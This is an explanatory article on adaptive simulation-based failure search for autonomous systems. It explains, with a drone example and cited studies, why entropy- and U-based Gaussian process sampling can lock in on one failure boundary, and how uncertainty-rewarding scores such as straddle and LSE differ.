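# Why adaptive failure search keeps refining one failure boundary and misses others

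## How adaptive search for failure boundaries works, and how it can miss one

Adaptive failure search tests an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or an unmanned submarine, in simulation. A program runs a test, records the result, and uses all the results so far to choose the next test. The aim is to map the boundary between the conditions where the system succeeds and those where it fails. Much of the theory comes from reliability analysis, in which engineers use much the same methods to assess structures and electronic parts.

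Testers use adaptive search because simulations are slow and there are too many possible tests to run them all. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* that one simulated mission can last several hours, and that if the control software cannot run faster than real time, each result takes as long as the mission itself. A tester picks a few parameters to vary, such as the position of an obstacle and the speed of the current. Each combination of values is a scenario, and all the combinations make up the scenario space. Testing ten values for each parameter takes 100 simulations with two parameters and a million with six.

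For each scenario x, the simulation returns a performance margin f(x), and the system fails when f(x) drops below a threshold h, usually set to 0. The tester learns very little from most scenarios, because their margins are far from the threshold and similar scenarios give the same result. The useful scenarios lie near the threshold, where a slight shift of an obstacle turns a completed mission into a failed one. A failure region is a connected part of the scenario space in which the system fails, and its edge is a failure boundary. There may be several such regions, separated by scenarios in which the system passes, and nobody knows beforehand how many there are.

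### The sampling loop

In this example, a small drone has to fly past a mast. The testers vary the crosswind speed and the mast's sideways position, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the scenario space is a square of area 1. The margin f(x) is the drone's closest distance to the mast minus the required clearance, in metres. The drone has two failure regions that the testers don't know about. In region A, a strong wind pushes the drone towards a mast on its right. In region B, the wind is light, the mast is on the left, and a flaw in the route planner sends the drone through too narrow a gap. Each region is a disc covering 5% of the square, and the two are far apart.

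An adaptive sampler, the procedure that picks each new scenario from the results so far, works through a loop:

1. It simulates a handful of seed samples, usually random or evenly spread.
2. It fits a surrogate to the results. A surrogate is a cheap statistical model that predicts the margin in scenarios nobody has simulated.
3. It rates a large number of candidate scenarios with a formula called an acquisition function, or score. This costs next to nothing, because it needs only the surrogate.
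4. It simulates the best-rated candidate.
5. It adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate and goes back to step 3, until the budget runs out or a stopping rule ends the search.

*Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke, 2026) describes the same cycle for designing manufactured parts. Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023) used a version of it in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* to test a motion planner on ten kinds of driving situation, such as another vehicle cutting in, each with five parameters. They allowed 1,000 simulations for each kind. The first 200 tested points where the surrogate was least certain. The other 800 tested the candidates that scored best on a combination of uncertainty and closeness to the boundary between pass and fail.

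That mixture reflects a trade-off that every such score has to make at each step between exploration (sampling where little is known) and exploitation (sampling near what the search has already found). The seed samples determine what there is to exploit at the start. With ten random seeds, the drone's testers have a 35% chance of hitting neither failure region and a 15% chance of hitting both. In the remaining half of cases, they have hit only one region when the adaptive phase starts. Suppose that region is A.

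### How a Gaussian process predicts an untested scenario

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, or GP. It gives every scenario a predicted mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is the model's uncertainty about its own prediction. In the common form with a prior mean of zero, which Tu and colleagues use, the formulas are

μ(x) = **k**(x)ᵀ (K + ε²I)⁻¹ **y**

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ (K + ε²I)⁻¹ **k**(x)

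The mean and variance both depend on the kernel k, which converts the distance between two scenarios into a degree of similarity. The list **k**(x) holds the similarity of the new scenario x to each scenario already simulated. The matrix K holds the similarities of the simulated scenarios to one another, and its inverse keeps ten near-identical samples from counting as ten independent pieces of evidence. The term ε²I, where I is the identity matrix, allows for noise in the simulator, and **y** is the list of observed margins. The mean is therefore a weighted sum of past results, with most of the weight usually on similar scenarios. The first term of the variance, k(x, x), is the uncertainty before any testing, and the second term subtracts the part that the existing samples explain.

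A common kernel is the squared exponential, k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two scenarios, s is the standard deviation before any data, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how far one result informs predictions about other scenarios. After a single noise-free simulation, σ is 47% of s at half a length scale away, 80% at one length scale, and 99% at two, where the simulation has barely reduced the uncertainty. If ℓ is 0.1, a sample in the drone's square informs only a small patch around it, while if ℓ is 0.5, ten scattered samples are enough to make σ small across almost the whole square.

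Nobody knows the right ℓ in advance. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (Cole, Gramacy and colleagues, 2021) estimates it by maximum likelihood, as Tu and colleagues do. This means choosing the value that makes the observed margins most probable. The estimate works as long as the samples are typical of the whole space, but an adaptive sampler's samples often are not.

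The observed margins **y** do not appear in the second formula, so once the kernel is fixed, σ(x) depends only on where the samples lie, however surprising their results were. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) describes how a sampler can use this property to choose several scenarios before any of their simulations has finished, updating σ after each choice. The same property means that a low σ shows only that x is close to the samples, measured in length scales.

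The predicted probability that a scenario x fails is Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the estimated edge of region A, μ is 0, so the probability is one half whatever the value of σ. Suppose another scenario lies inside the undiscovered region B, where the drone always fails, but a few safe results nearby have led the surrogate to predict a margin of 2 metres. The predicted probability of failure is then 9% if σ is 1.5 metres, and about 1 in 30,000 if σ is 0.5 metres.

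### Lock-in and two things that resemble it

Lock-in means that an adaptive sampler keeps sampling near a boundary it has already found while leaving another unvisited. In the drone example, the sampler keeps running simulations around the edge of A, each locating that edge a little more exactly, and runs none in B. The strength of this tendency depends on the sampler's score, the length scale and the seeds.

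This behaviour has no settled name. Some authors call it "myopic" or "too exploitative", while Betti and colleagues, who give the plainest recent description, call it "mode-collapse". They describe it in support vector machines, classifiers that draw the dividing line directly without predicting a margin, when the sampler always queries the candidate closest to the current line. They say such samplers have three problems, all of which the drone's testers face: they pile up redundant samples on the same stretch of boundary, their outcome can depend heavily on the first estimate of the boundary, and they may perform poorly when the boundary has several disconnected parts.

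A search can still find failure regions that its seeds missed. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) reports a search on a standard two-parameter test function with four separate failure regions. The search started from only five seeds, which missed three of the regions, but it had found all four by the 45th sample. Bad seeds make lock-in possible, but the rest of the search method determines whether it happens and whether it lasts until the budget runs out.

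Some test designs, however, leave the search little chance of finding a boundary that its first samples missed. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for testing robot control policies, spreads its first batch of simulations evenly over the whole scenario space. It then cuts each continuous parameter's range into ten bins, keeps the bins with a success rate between 30% and 70%, and confines a second batch of 10,000 simulations to the overlap of those ranges. The second batch cannot find a failure region outside that overlap, no matter how many simulations it runs. Only the first batch can find such a region, and it will catch large ones easily but small ones only by luck.

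Many samples along one boundary are not enough to diagnose lock-in, because a long boundary needs many samples. With two parameters the boundary is a curve, and about 40 well-placed samples put every point of region A's edge within 0.01 of a simulated scenario. With five parameters the boundary is a four-dimensional surface, and one region may reasonably need thousands of samples. Mullins and colleagues saw the required effort rise steeply when they went from two parameters to three. If region B did not exist, the same samples around A would be a good result. The diagnosis also depends on the purpose of the test. Buckingham and colleagues want the design least likely to fail when manufacturing errors shift it slightly, so only the parts of the boundary near that design concern them, and they criticise existing methods for exploring the whole boundary evenly. The drone's case is lock-in because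 the testers want all the boundaries and one of them has no samples.

A search that has found no failure has no boundary to refine. It may have used too few samples, the failures may be too rare, or the system may be safe. Even with 20 random seeds, the drone's testers find no failure 12% of the time. This is arguably less dangerous than finding only region A, because a report of zero failures leads readers to ask whether anyone looked hard enough, and a sharp boundary around region A does not.

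### Why the search cannot see what it has missed

The surrogate both predicts that region B is safe and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. If its length scale is too long, or a few safe samples happen to lie around the region, the predicted mean μ indicates safety and the standard deviation σ is small. The score used to choose simulations depends only on μ and σ, so the search runs none in region B that could correct the surrogate.

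Stopping rules have the same problem. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, used a common type (Kriging is another name for GP prediction). The rule takes a large population of scenarios and adds up the surrogate's own probability of having mislabelled each one. It divides the sum by the number of scenarios labelled as failing, and the search stops when the ratio stays at or below 2% for two rounds in a row. In the drone example, suppose the surrogate labels region A correctly, gives scenarios in B an average failure probability of one in a thousand, and assigns zero probability of error outside B. The ratio is then 0.05 × 0.001 / 0.05, or 0.1%, which is a twentieth of the threshold, so the search stops. The true ratio is 100%, because the surrogate wrongly labels as many scenarios safe as it correctly labels failing.

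Yeh's experiments show how often this occurs on benchmark problems from structural engineering, where the right answer is known. In 198 runs on systems with several separate ways to fail, the surrogate's final probability for at least one of them was off by more than a factor of two. All 198 runs underestimated the overall probability of failure. In 17 of them, the estimate met the stopping rule although it was between 11% and 62% too low. The other 181 ran out of budget first. Few of these wrong estimates met the rule, but a tester whose estimate meets it still cannot tell whether that estimate is wrong too. Yeh recommends checking coverage separately, whatever the sampling method.

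Cole and colleagues describe a related trap, in which σ becomes small around an estimated boundary far from the true one. To avoid it, they choose candidates partly at random, so that the search sometimes takes an almost equally good scenario elsewhere.

A check that doesn't depend on the surrogate can use simulations of randomly chosen scenarios. It takes 59 of them to have a 95% chance of landing at least once in a region that fills 5% of the space, and 598 for a region that fills 0.5%. Since each mission takes several hours to simulate, 598 simulations require a lot of computing time.

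### Sensitivity, coverage and precision

Three measures describe how well a search has done, and lock-in affects them differently.

Sensitivity is the share of truly failing scenarios that the surrogate labels as failing. For the locked-in drone search it is 50%, because A and B are the same size and the surrogate labels only A as failing. This is hard to see from overall accuracy, because the surrogate labels 95% of the square correctly.

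Coverage is the share of the true boundary that the search has sampled, and precision is the share of samples that lie near a true boundary. Both need a definition of "near". Mullins and colleagues count a sample as precise if it falls within 5% of a known boundary, and a piece of boundary as covered if there is a sample within 1% of it. Let the drone search consist of ten seeds, none of them near an edge, and 90 samples spaced along the edge of A. Reading the percentages as fractions of each parameter's range, it compares with 100 purely random scenarios like this:

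| | Locked-in search | 100 random scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | about 16% |
| Coverage | 50% | about 3% |
| Chance of a sample inside both regions | 0% | about 99% |

High precision with coverage stuck at one half indicates lock-in here. But as the right-hand column shows, the locked-in search easily beats the random one on both measures, even though the random search is almost certain to reveal that region B exists. With a tight tolerance, the scores depend mostly on how carefully a search traces a boundary and hardly at all on whether it discovers one, so the number of regions found should be reported alongside them.

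Tu and colleagues use "coverage" differently, to mean the share of the scenario space that the surrogate labels pass or fail with enough confidence. Their method reached 94.3% coverage but correctly labelled only 58.9% of the failing scenarios, and that was far better than the older methods they compared it with. A surrogate can therefore label most of the space confidently and still miss many failures. Those failures may not be in undiscovered regions, since misplacing the edges of known regions would have the same effect.

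Measuring coverage in the stricter sense requires knowing the true boundary, which is possible on test functions and in the few studies that can simulate every scenario. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) ran all 1,152 scenarios of a grid for a controller that performs J-turns, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards. They then replayed an adaptive search (one without a GP) on the stored results. The search used 631 scenarios and reached 92.8% of the boundary. An index that only checks whether every value of every parameter has appeared in some test gave a perfect score of 1. The search missed two small islands of success in failing territory, where it had tried 36 and 32 scenarios and found only failures. This error was on the safe side, because it treated safe conditions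 as unsafe. With success and failure swapped, the search would have missed islands of failure like the drone's region B.

Military test ranges can run very few live trials, and Mullins and colleagues built their software so that test designers could choose those trials from scenarios next to the boundaries it finds. If the search has found only region A, every live flight near a limit will be in strong wind with the mast on the right. The plan will look thorough, and the drone will enter service with light wind marked as safe. A flight meant to be routine could also end up inside region B. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran just two J-turns on a real car and used the simulated map to place both where it predicted success, a sensible precaution that depends on the map being accurate. Live trials are also needed to check simulated failures, which often do not carry over to the real system, a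 problem that *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) sets out to address. A few flights around region A can show whether its simulated boundary is real, but the map shows no boundary around region B, so nobody has a reason to schedule the flight that would expose the mistake.

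## Scores based on pass/fail uncertainty: a plateau function and an airfoil

Whether the drone search ever leaves region A depends partly on how it scores scenarios. One natural rule is to pick the scenario whose outcome is hardest to predict. In *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes*, Booth, Renganathan and Gramacy (2024) study entropy, the most popular score of this type, which they call "famously myopic". They propose a replacement and test it on artificial functions and a simulated section of an aircraft wing.

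### Entropy and the U-function give the same ranking

For any threshold h, the predicted probability of failure under the GP is

p(x) = Φ((h − μ(x)) / σ(x))

Entropy turns this probability into a measure of doubt:

H(x) = −p(x) ln p(x) − (1 − p(x)) ln(1 − p(x))

The score is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693) when p is one half. Swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change it, so a scenario with a 90% chance of failing scores the same as one with a 90% chance of passing.

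Structural engineers use a simpler formula for the same purpose. In the method of Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, the program draws a large random pool of candidates and simulates the one with the smallest value of

U(x) = |μ(x) − h| / σ(x)

U is the number of standard deviations between the predicted margin and the threshold h. The surrogate labels a scenario as passing or failing by which side of h the mean μ lies on, and the probability that this label is wrong is Φ(−U). *Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability* (2010) sets out this form of the score. This probability is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and entropy is the same for both. Entropy therefore depends on μ, σ and h only through U, and it falls as U rises, so the candidate with the highest entropy is always the one with the smallest U.

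Results about one score therefore apply to the other, as long as the candidates are the same. The usual stopping rule for U ends the search once every candidate has a U of at least 2. *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023) notes that the chance of a wrong label is then at most 2.3%. The equivalent rule for entropy is to stop when no candidate scores above 0.109. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) warns that the method relies heavily on the GP's probabilities being right near the failure region.

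### A known boundary keeps its full score

Suppose the drone's testers have two candidates left to choose from. Candidate A lies on the edge of region A, where they have already run many simulations. Candidate B lies inside the undiscovered region B, far from any sample.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted margin μ | 0 m | 1.5 m |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.01 m | 1 m |
| Predicted probability of failure | 50% | 6.7% |
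| U (smallest wins) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Entropy (largest wins) | 0.693 | 0.245 |

A ranks above B under both scores. The surrogate already places A's margin within about 2 centimetres of the threshold, so simulating A will barely move the estimated edge. But B's margin could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 3.5 metres, and simulating it would reveal a whole failure region.

More samples around A do not change the ranking. Wherever μ equals h, p is one half and the entropy is ln 2, whether σ is a metre or a millimetre. As σ shrinks, the strip of high-entropy scenarios along the edge narrows, but its peak stays at the same height. Such a peak always exists once the search has found one clear pass and one clear failure, because the predicted mean varies continuously and must equal h somewhere on every path between them. A program that always found the highest-entropy scenario in the continuous space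 would therefore never simulate B while B's predicted margin stayed at 1.5 metres.

Greater uncertainty about B would help only up to a point. Far from all samples, the GP returns to its prior mean and standard deviation, so the entropy there depends on the prior probability of failure. Entropy is about 0.325 if that probability is 10% but only 0.056 if it is 1%, so the search is less likely to sample unexplored areas when failures are rarer.

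The exception is when the prior mean equals the threshold, as with a zero-mean GP and a threshold of 0, which is common in worked examples. An unvisited scenario then has a 50% predicted chance of failure and scores the same as the known boundary, so the search explores without an added rule to make it do so. Cole and colleagues caution against setting the threshold to zero merely for convenience, because in their experience extreme thresholds are harder than central ones. An entropy search that explores well with a central threshold may stay near the known boundary on a system that rarely fails.

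Unlike some older scores, this one doesn't account for how much is left to learn. Bichon and colleagues' score, for instance, multiplies a function of p by σ, and Ranjan and colleagues' score multiplies a function of p by σ². With a window of two standard deviations around the threshold, Bichon's formula gives candidate A about 0.012 and candidate B about 0.64, which reverses the choice.

### "In-filling" and the empty corner

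Booth and colleagues write that many scores guarantee the search will eventually reach neglected areas. Sampling one area lowers the score there, until a neglected area has the highest score and gets the next simulation. They call this "in-filling" and say it will never happen when entropy is the score.

They illustrate the point with the plateau function, which is almost flat at two levels with a steep drop between them. Their figure uses a surrogate fitted to 15 random samples in a two-parameter square. The entropy map shows a narrow ridge along the whole predicted boundary. Part of the ridge runs right beside existing samples, where σ is low, but entropy there is as high as on the rest of the ridge. The upper-right corner contains no samples, and the high σ there produces a second, lower peak that never rises above the ridge, however many simulations the search adds.

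Ignoring the empty corner would do little harm here. By the function's formula, the failing scenarios form a single triangle in the opposite corner, covering about 22% of the square, and the empty corner is well inside the safe region. The figure shows how entropy ranks an unexplored area, but there is no second failure region for the search to miss. It also shows a milder fault along the boundary. Every point on the ridge has the same score, so the score doesn't direct the search to the stretches with no samples nearby.

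### Choosing among the best trade-offs

Booth and colleagues keep entropy but also consider σ. One candidate dominates another if it has both higher entropy and higher σ. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front, and the program picks one of them uniformly at random.

Candidates A and B are both on the front, because A has more entropy and B has more uncertainty. In practice, a candidate rarely sits exactly on the predicted edge. If A is half a centimetre off it, so that μ is 0.005 metres, its entropy drops to 0.618. Another candidate, on a thinly sampled stretch of the same edge, might have a μ of 0.03 metres and a σ of 0.3, giving an entropy of 0.690. That candidate has more entropy and more uncertainty than A, so A leaves the front, but B stays. If the front has ten members at each step and B is always one of them, the search has a 93% chance of simulating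 B within 25 steps.

Multiplying entropy by the variance, as Bryan and colleagues did in 2005, also rewards uncertainty, but the result depends on how the two quantities are scaled. The Pareto front depends only on how the candidates rank on each measure, so changing the units does not affect it.

To generate candidates, the program joins neighbouring samples into triangles (or their equivalents in higher dimensions) that fill the space between them without overlapping, and places a candidate at the centre of each. It also places candidates outside the outermost samples, 90% of the way to the limit of the scenario space. Earlier work on optimisation placed them only halfway, but failure boundaries often lie near the limits. When there are too many candidates, the program keeps some next to the samples whose margins are closest to the threshold and draws the rest at random. Large gaps between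 samples therefore produce candidates without an optimiser having to find a thin ridge, though the random draw may drop them. The triangulation becomes very slow with many parameters, and the practical limit is around eight, according to the paper.

But including σ does not spread exploration evenly. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) generated 10,000 random sets of 15 samples in a square and found where the GP's variance was highest in each. These points were concentrated in the corners, which have samples on fewer sides. The high-σ end of the Pareto front is likely to have the same bias, especially since many candidates are placed near the corners and edges of the space. A small failure region in the middle will be simulated only if a candidate falls inside it and no corner candidate beats that candidate on both measures.

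*Actively Learning Joint Contours of Multiple Computer Experiments* (2025) searches several simulators for a point where each reaches its target value. It uses separate procedures for exploiting and exploring, and a rule decides at each step which to run.

### The experiments

Booth and colleagues compared three adaptive searches. The first used entropy alone, with an ordinary GP and Cole and colleagues' local search of the entropy surface. The other two used the Pareto choice, one with an ordinary GP and one with a deep GP. They also fitted each type of GP to a Latin hypercube of the same final size, a design that spreads all its samples evenly before any results are in.

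A deep GP is two GPs in sequence. The first stretches and compresses the scenario space, and the second predicts the margin in the distorted space. An ordinary GP assumes the margin varies at a similar rate everywhere, so on the plateau function it makes the drop too gentle and the flat parts too wavy. The deep GP can stretch the area around the drop and compress the rest.

| Test | Parameters | Seeds | Final number of simulations | Repetitions | Failure regions |
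|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2 | 5 | 30 | 50 | 1 |
| Plateau | 5 | 20 | 150 | 50 | 1 |
| Cross-in-tray | 2 | 50 | 300 | 20 | 4 |
| RAE-2822 airfoil | 7 | 100 | 500 | 10 | apparently 1 |

The main measure was sensitivity. On the two-parameter plateau, the Pareto search with the deep GP began with the same sensitivity as the search with an ordinary GP, but its sensitivity was higher after a few simulations and stayed higher. All three adaptive searches had higher sensitivity than the static designs for the same surrogates. A three-layer deep GP did not improve the median result, did worse in its worst runs and took twice as long to compute.

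With five parameters, the deep GP's lead appeared to grow. However, 130 simulations chosen adaptively by entropy alone sometimes gave the same surrogate lower sensitivity than 130 from a static design, which ignores the results. This happened even though the function has only one boundary and about 31% of its scenarios fail. The paper attributes it to clustered samples.

The cross-in-tray function is most like the drone's situation because it has several failure regions. It has four peaks, one in each quarter of the square, and a scenario fails if it is high enough on one of them. In the function's standard form, each failure region covers roughly 9% of the square. The deep GP with the Pareto choice again had the highest sensitivity. Maps of one run of each method show the entropy samples bunched together and the Pareto samples spread more fully along the boundary.

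Even this test provides little evidence about whether a search can find an unknown region, because the search begins with 50 seeds. Fifty random seeds would miss any given region less than 1% of the time, and evenly spread ones should do at least as well. Almost every run therefore starts with samples in all four regions, so the test measures how evenly a search divides its effort among boundaries it can already detect. A version with five or ten seeds would have been a much better test of lock-in.

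### The airfoil

The last test uses the RAE-2822 airfoil (a wing cross-section) at speeds where some of the air flows slower than sound and some faster. The seven parameters are the angle of attack, the Mach number (speed relative to that of sound), the Reynolds number (which governs how the air flows over the surface) and four changes to the airfoil's shape. The simulator returns the ratio of lift to drag, which is used as the margin, and the design fails when this ratio drops below h = 3.

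One simulation takes 20 to 30 minutes on a single processor, or about 150 seconds on eight. A static design of 500 simulations took nearly 20 hours. The 4,500 simulations used to check the surrogates took more than a week, according to *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments* (2023), an earlier version of the study.

The Pareto search with the deep GP outperformed the 500-run static designs after as few as 200 simulations, saving almost 12 hours of computing. The earlier version of the study reports that performance levelled off after several hundred more simulations, and suggests treating this as a sign to stop. But testers can't use it to judge whether they have found every failure region, because a search stuck on one boundary would level off too.

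Booth and colleagues did not run entropy alone on the airfoil, so the result gives no direct evidence that their score beats entropy on a real engineering problem. All the failures occurred at low angles of attack and high speeds, so it was appropriate that most of the samples went to low angles. The same distribution of samples would have been concerning if there had been a second failure region at high angles.

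### How much of the gain comes from the score

The experiments isolate the deep GP's contribution fairly well. Two of the searches differed only in the surrogate; both used the Pareto choice and the same kind of candidates. The deep GP did better on the synthetic functions. It also beat the ordinary GP on the airfoil when both had the same 500 static simulations, so the choice of samples could not explain the difference.

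The score's contribution is harder to isolate. The entropy search and the Pareto search with an ordinary GP differ in their scores, but also in how they generate candidates and estimate the length scale. The entropy search uses the single most likely length scale, while the Pareto search averages over many plausible values. All three differences could contribute to any difference in sensitivity. The comparison is missing a deep GP with entropy alone, because a deep GP makes the optimisation in Cole and colleagues' search impractical.

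They also did not test entropy in its purest form. Cole and colleagues' method deliberately accepts local peaks, such as the one in the empty corner, which already corrects some of the fault. A search that always went to the highest point would probably have done worse. The case against entropy therefore rests mainly on the mathematics, though the clustered samples and the poor five-parameter runs support it.

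The paper proposing the Pareto choice says that if the failure region is very small or its boundary is simple, exploration may waste simulations and Cole and colleagues' search may do better. This assumes that the search has already found the region. When testers do not know how many regions there are, the seeds are most likely to miss a small one.

### What can end the sampling of a known boundary

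A known boundary keeps its score forever only if the program can choose any point in a continuous space. AK-MCS chooses from a fixed pool and simulates each member at most once, so it eventually runs out of candidates on the known boundary. Suppose the pool contains 30,000 scenarios spread evenly over the drone's square, and the margin near region A's boundary changes by 1 metre for every tenth of a parameter's range. If σ is 0.01 metres along the boundary, about 71 pool members have a U below 1.5 and rank ahead of candidate B. The sampler reaches B after at most 71 more simulations, and probably sooner, because each one also reduces σ for its neighbours. A finer pool, normally an improvement, makes this kind of lock-in last longer. With a million members, nearly 2,400 rank ahead of B, far more than most budgets allow the sampler to simulate.

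B's U of 1.5 is below 2, so under the usual stopping rule the search must continue until it simulates B or other results raise B's U to at least 2. For B, lock-in therefore only causes a delay, provided the budget lasts. If the surrogate had instead predicted a margin of 2 metres with a σ of 0.5, U would be 4 and the search could stop without visiting region B.

*Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability* tested each score 100 times on a two-parameter function with four failure regions, using ten seeds and a pool of 30,000 candidates. With the U-type score, the estimated failure probability settled to within 10% after an average of 21.0 further simulations, compared with 16.1 for one of the scores that average the remaining uncertainty over the whole space. Settling to within 1% took 36.4 and 36.0 simulations, respectively. The U-type score fell behind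 early, while the search was still getting a rough picture of the failure regions, but had almost caught up by the time the estimate settled to within 1%.

Yeh found more lasting misses, but they were rare. In 5 of 60 runs across three problems with four failure regions each, the pool version of U never sampled one of the regions. Yeh calls minimising U without a pool "degenerate", because U approaches 0 everywhere on the predicted boundary, including parts too remote to affect the failure probability much. In a small trial on one of these problems, with four scenarios chosen at a time, all ten continuous searches on U ran out of budget, while four of five pool searches met the stopping rule. The continuous searches still missed little, with median errors of only 3.2% and 0.9%, depending on the optimiser.

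A common remedy is to multiply the score by the probability of each scenario occurring in service, which keeps the search away from remote areas. This can also make lock-in worse, because one stretch of boundary has the highest score and an optimiser can keep returning to it. When Yeh combined such a score with a gradient-based optimiser, the search never sampled one of the regions in 45 of 60 runs, and in 59 it got the probability of at least one region wrong by more than a factor of two. A swarm optimiser using the same score made errors that large in fewer runs on all three problems, so the search method matters as well as the score. The pool version of U differs from the gradient-based search in both score and search method, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each difference contributed.

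A finite pool can also be useful once the surrogate has stopped improving. In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Booth and Renganathan (2024) use the remaining budget to simulate the pool members with the highest entropy, replacing the least certain labels with simulated results. A scenario cannot be chosen again once it has been simulated, which keeps the search from returning endlessly to the same failure boundary.

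New results can also break the pattern by moving the predicted boundary. Early in a search, when σ on the edge of region A may be a metre, one surprising result can shift the edge by a tenth of the parameter's range. It can also pull the predicted mean below the threshold somewhere else, which creates a new predicted boundary where the entropy is ln 2, the same as on the edge of A. Once σ is down to a centimetre, a typical result moves the edge by only about a thousandth of the range. An accidental discovery is therefore most likely early on and becomes less likely as the search refines what it has found.

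If random gusts make the drone's margin vary by 0.5 metres from run to run, one simulation cannot show whether a scenario near the edge passes on average. Even 25 repeats leave a σ of about 0.1 metres. Some clustering is then necessary, particularly when the noise is heavy-tailed and occasional results are far off, a case Ludkovski (2018) studies in *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation*. But noise does not direct the sampler to B, because the entropy on the known edge is still ln 2. *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning* (2024) describes a score that rates a candidate by how much simulating it would reduce the chance of a wrong label, so a scenario that would still be equally likely to pass or fail after another simulation gets a low score.

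## Scores that reward uncertainty: Himmelblau's function and aircraft encounters

Entropy holds a search at a known boundary because it takes no account of how much the search can still learn there. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, described this fault and proposed a score called straddle to correct it. They wanted to know which values of seven cosmological parameters fit the measured background radiation of the universe. Their score is

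straddle(x) = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − h|

The first term is half the width of the surrogate's 95% interval for the margin, and the second is the distance from the predicted margin to the threshold. The score is therefore how far the interval extends past the threshold, and it is negative when the whole interval lies on one side of it.

Candidate A, on the well-sampled edge of region A, has a μ of 0 and a σ of 0.01, so it scores 0.02. Candidate B, inside the undiscovered region, has a μ of 1.5 and a σ of 1, so it scores 0.46. The search simulates B next and finds the second region. Each extra sample on the edge of A lowers σ there and brings the score closer to 0, which produces the in-filling that the entropy score lacks.

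Bryan and colleagues compared several scores on test functions. At each step, the program drew random candidates (1,000 in the first test) and simulated the best-rated one. The table gives the average number of simulations before the surrogate labelled 99% of test points correctly, or 95% when there were four parameters.

| Score | Sinusoid, 2 parameters | DeBoor function, 2 parameters | Sinusoid, 4 parameters |
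|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Entropy | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Variance (σ²) | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Entropy × variance | 117 | 1,621 | 1,210 |
| Probability of a wrong label × σ | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

The boundary of the two-parameter sinusoid consists of several separate pieces. Random sampling mapped it in about 600 simulations, while a search guided by entropy had not mapped it after 10,000. A search guided by variance alone explores thoroughly but wastes simulations because, as Betti and colleagues point out, variance does not account for where the boundary is. The three scores that combine closeness to the threshold with uncertainty all did well, and none was best throughout.

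In the cosmological problem, the straddle search found a third group of well-fitting parameter values. About 5,500 of its 603,000 points fell in that group, whereas an earlier grid of 5.6 million points had none there. The score may not fully explain this result, because the search started from several hundred thousand random simulations from previous work, some of which may already have been in the third group.

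### LSE: the same score with permanent labels

Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, turned the idea into an algorithm called LSE, which labels scenarios as it goes. It works on a finite list of scenarios:

1. For each unlabelled scenario, it computes the interval from μ − bσ to μ + bσ, where b is a chosen multiplier. It keeps only the part that overlaps with all the scenario's earlier intervals, so the interval can shrink but never grow.
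2. If the interval lies entirely above the threshold, give or take a small tolerance, it labels the scenario as passing. If the interval lies entirely below, it labels the scenario as failing.
3. Among the scenarios still unlabelled, it simulates the one with the greatest ambiguity, which is the distance from the threshold to the nearer end of the interval.

Without the overlap rule, the ambiguity is bσ − |μ − h|, and setting b to 1.96 gives the straddle score. The two methods performed about equally on both of the paper's datasets, one of internet delays to 1,768 servers and the other of algae levels in Lake Zurich.

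If the true function is a random draw from a GP whose kernel the tester knows, LSE is guaranteed to finish after a bounded number of steps, and with high probability every scenario it mislabels has a margin within the tolerance of the threshold. This guarantee requires a large multiplier b. For 10,000 scenarios and a 5% chance of error, b starts at 5.0 and reaches 6.6 by the hundredth step. Gotovos and colleagues found this too conservative and used 3 in their experiments.

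This difference can change how LSE labels a drone scenario. Suppose the surrogate predicts a margin of 2 metres inside region B with a σ of 0.5. With b at 3, the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 metres, so LSE labels the scenario as passing. With b at 5, the interval reaches down to −0.5 metres, so LSE leaves the scenario unlabelled. LSE never revises a label, so an early mistake is permanent. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, saw the effect of this rule in MELK, a later algorithm that doesn't revise its labels either. On measurements of silicon ingots for solar cells, MELK levelled off at a lower accuracy than every method that could revise its labels.

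### Why a confident mistake goes unsampled

Straddle reconsiders every scenario at each step, but it can still miss the surrogate's errors. Its score is 1.96σ, which is never negative, wherever μ equals the threshold h, and it is below 0 wherever the 95% interval excludes h. So if the surrogate predicts a boundary anywhere, and the program can choose any point in the continuous space, it will never simulate a scenario whose 95% interval lies entirely on the wrong side of the threshold.

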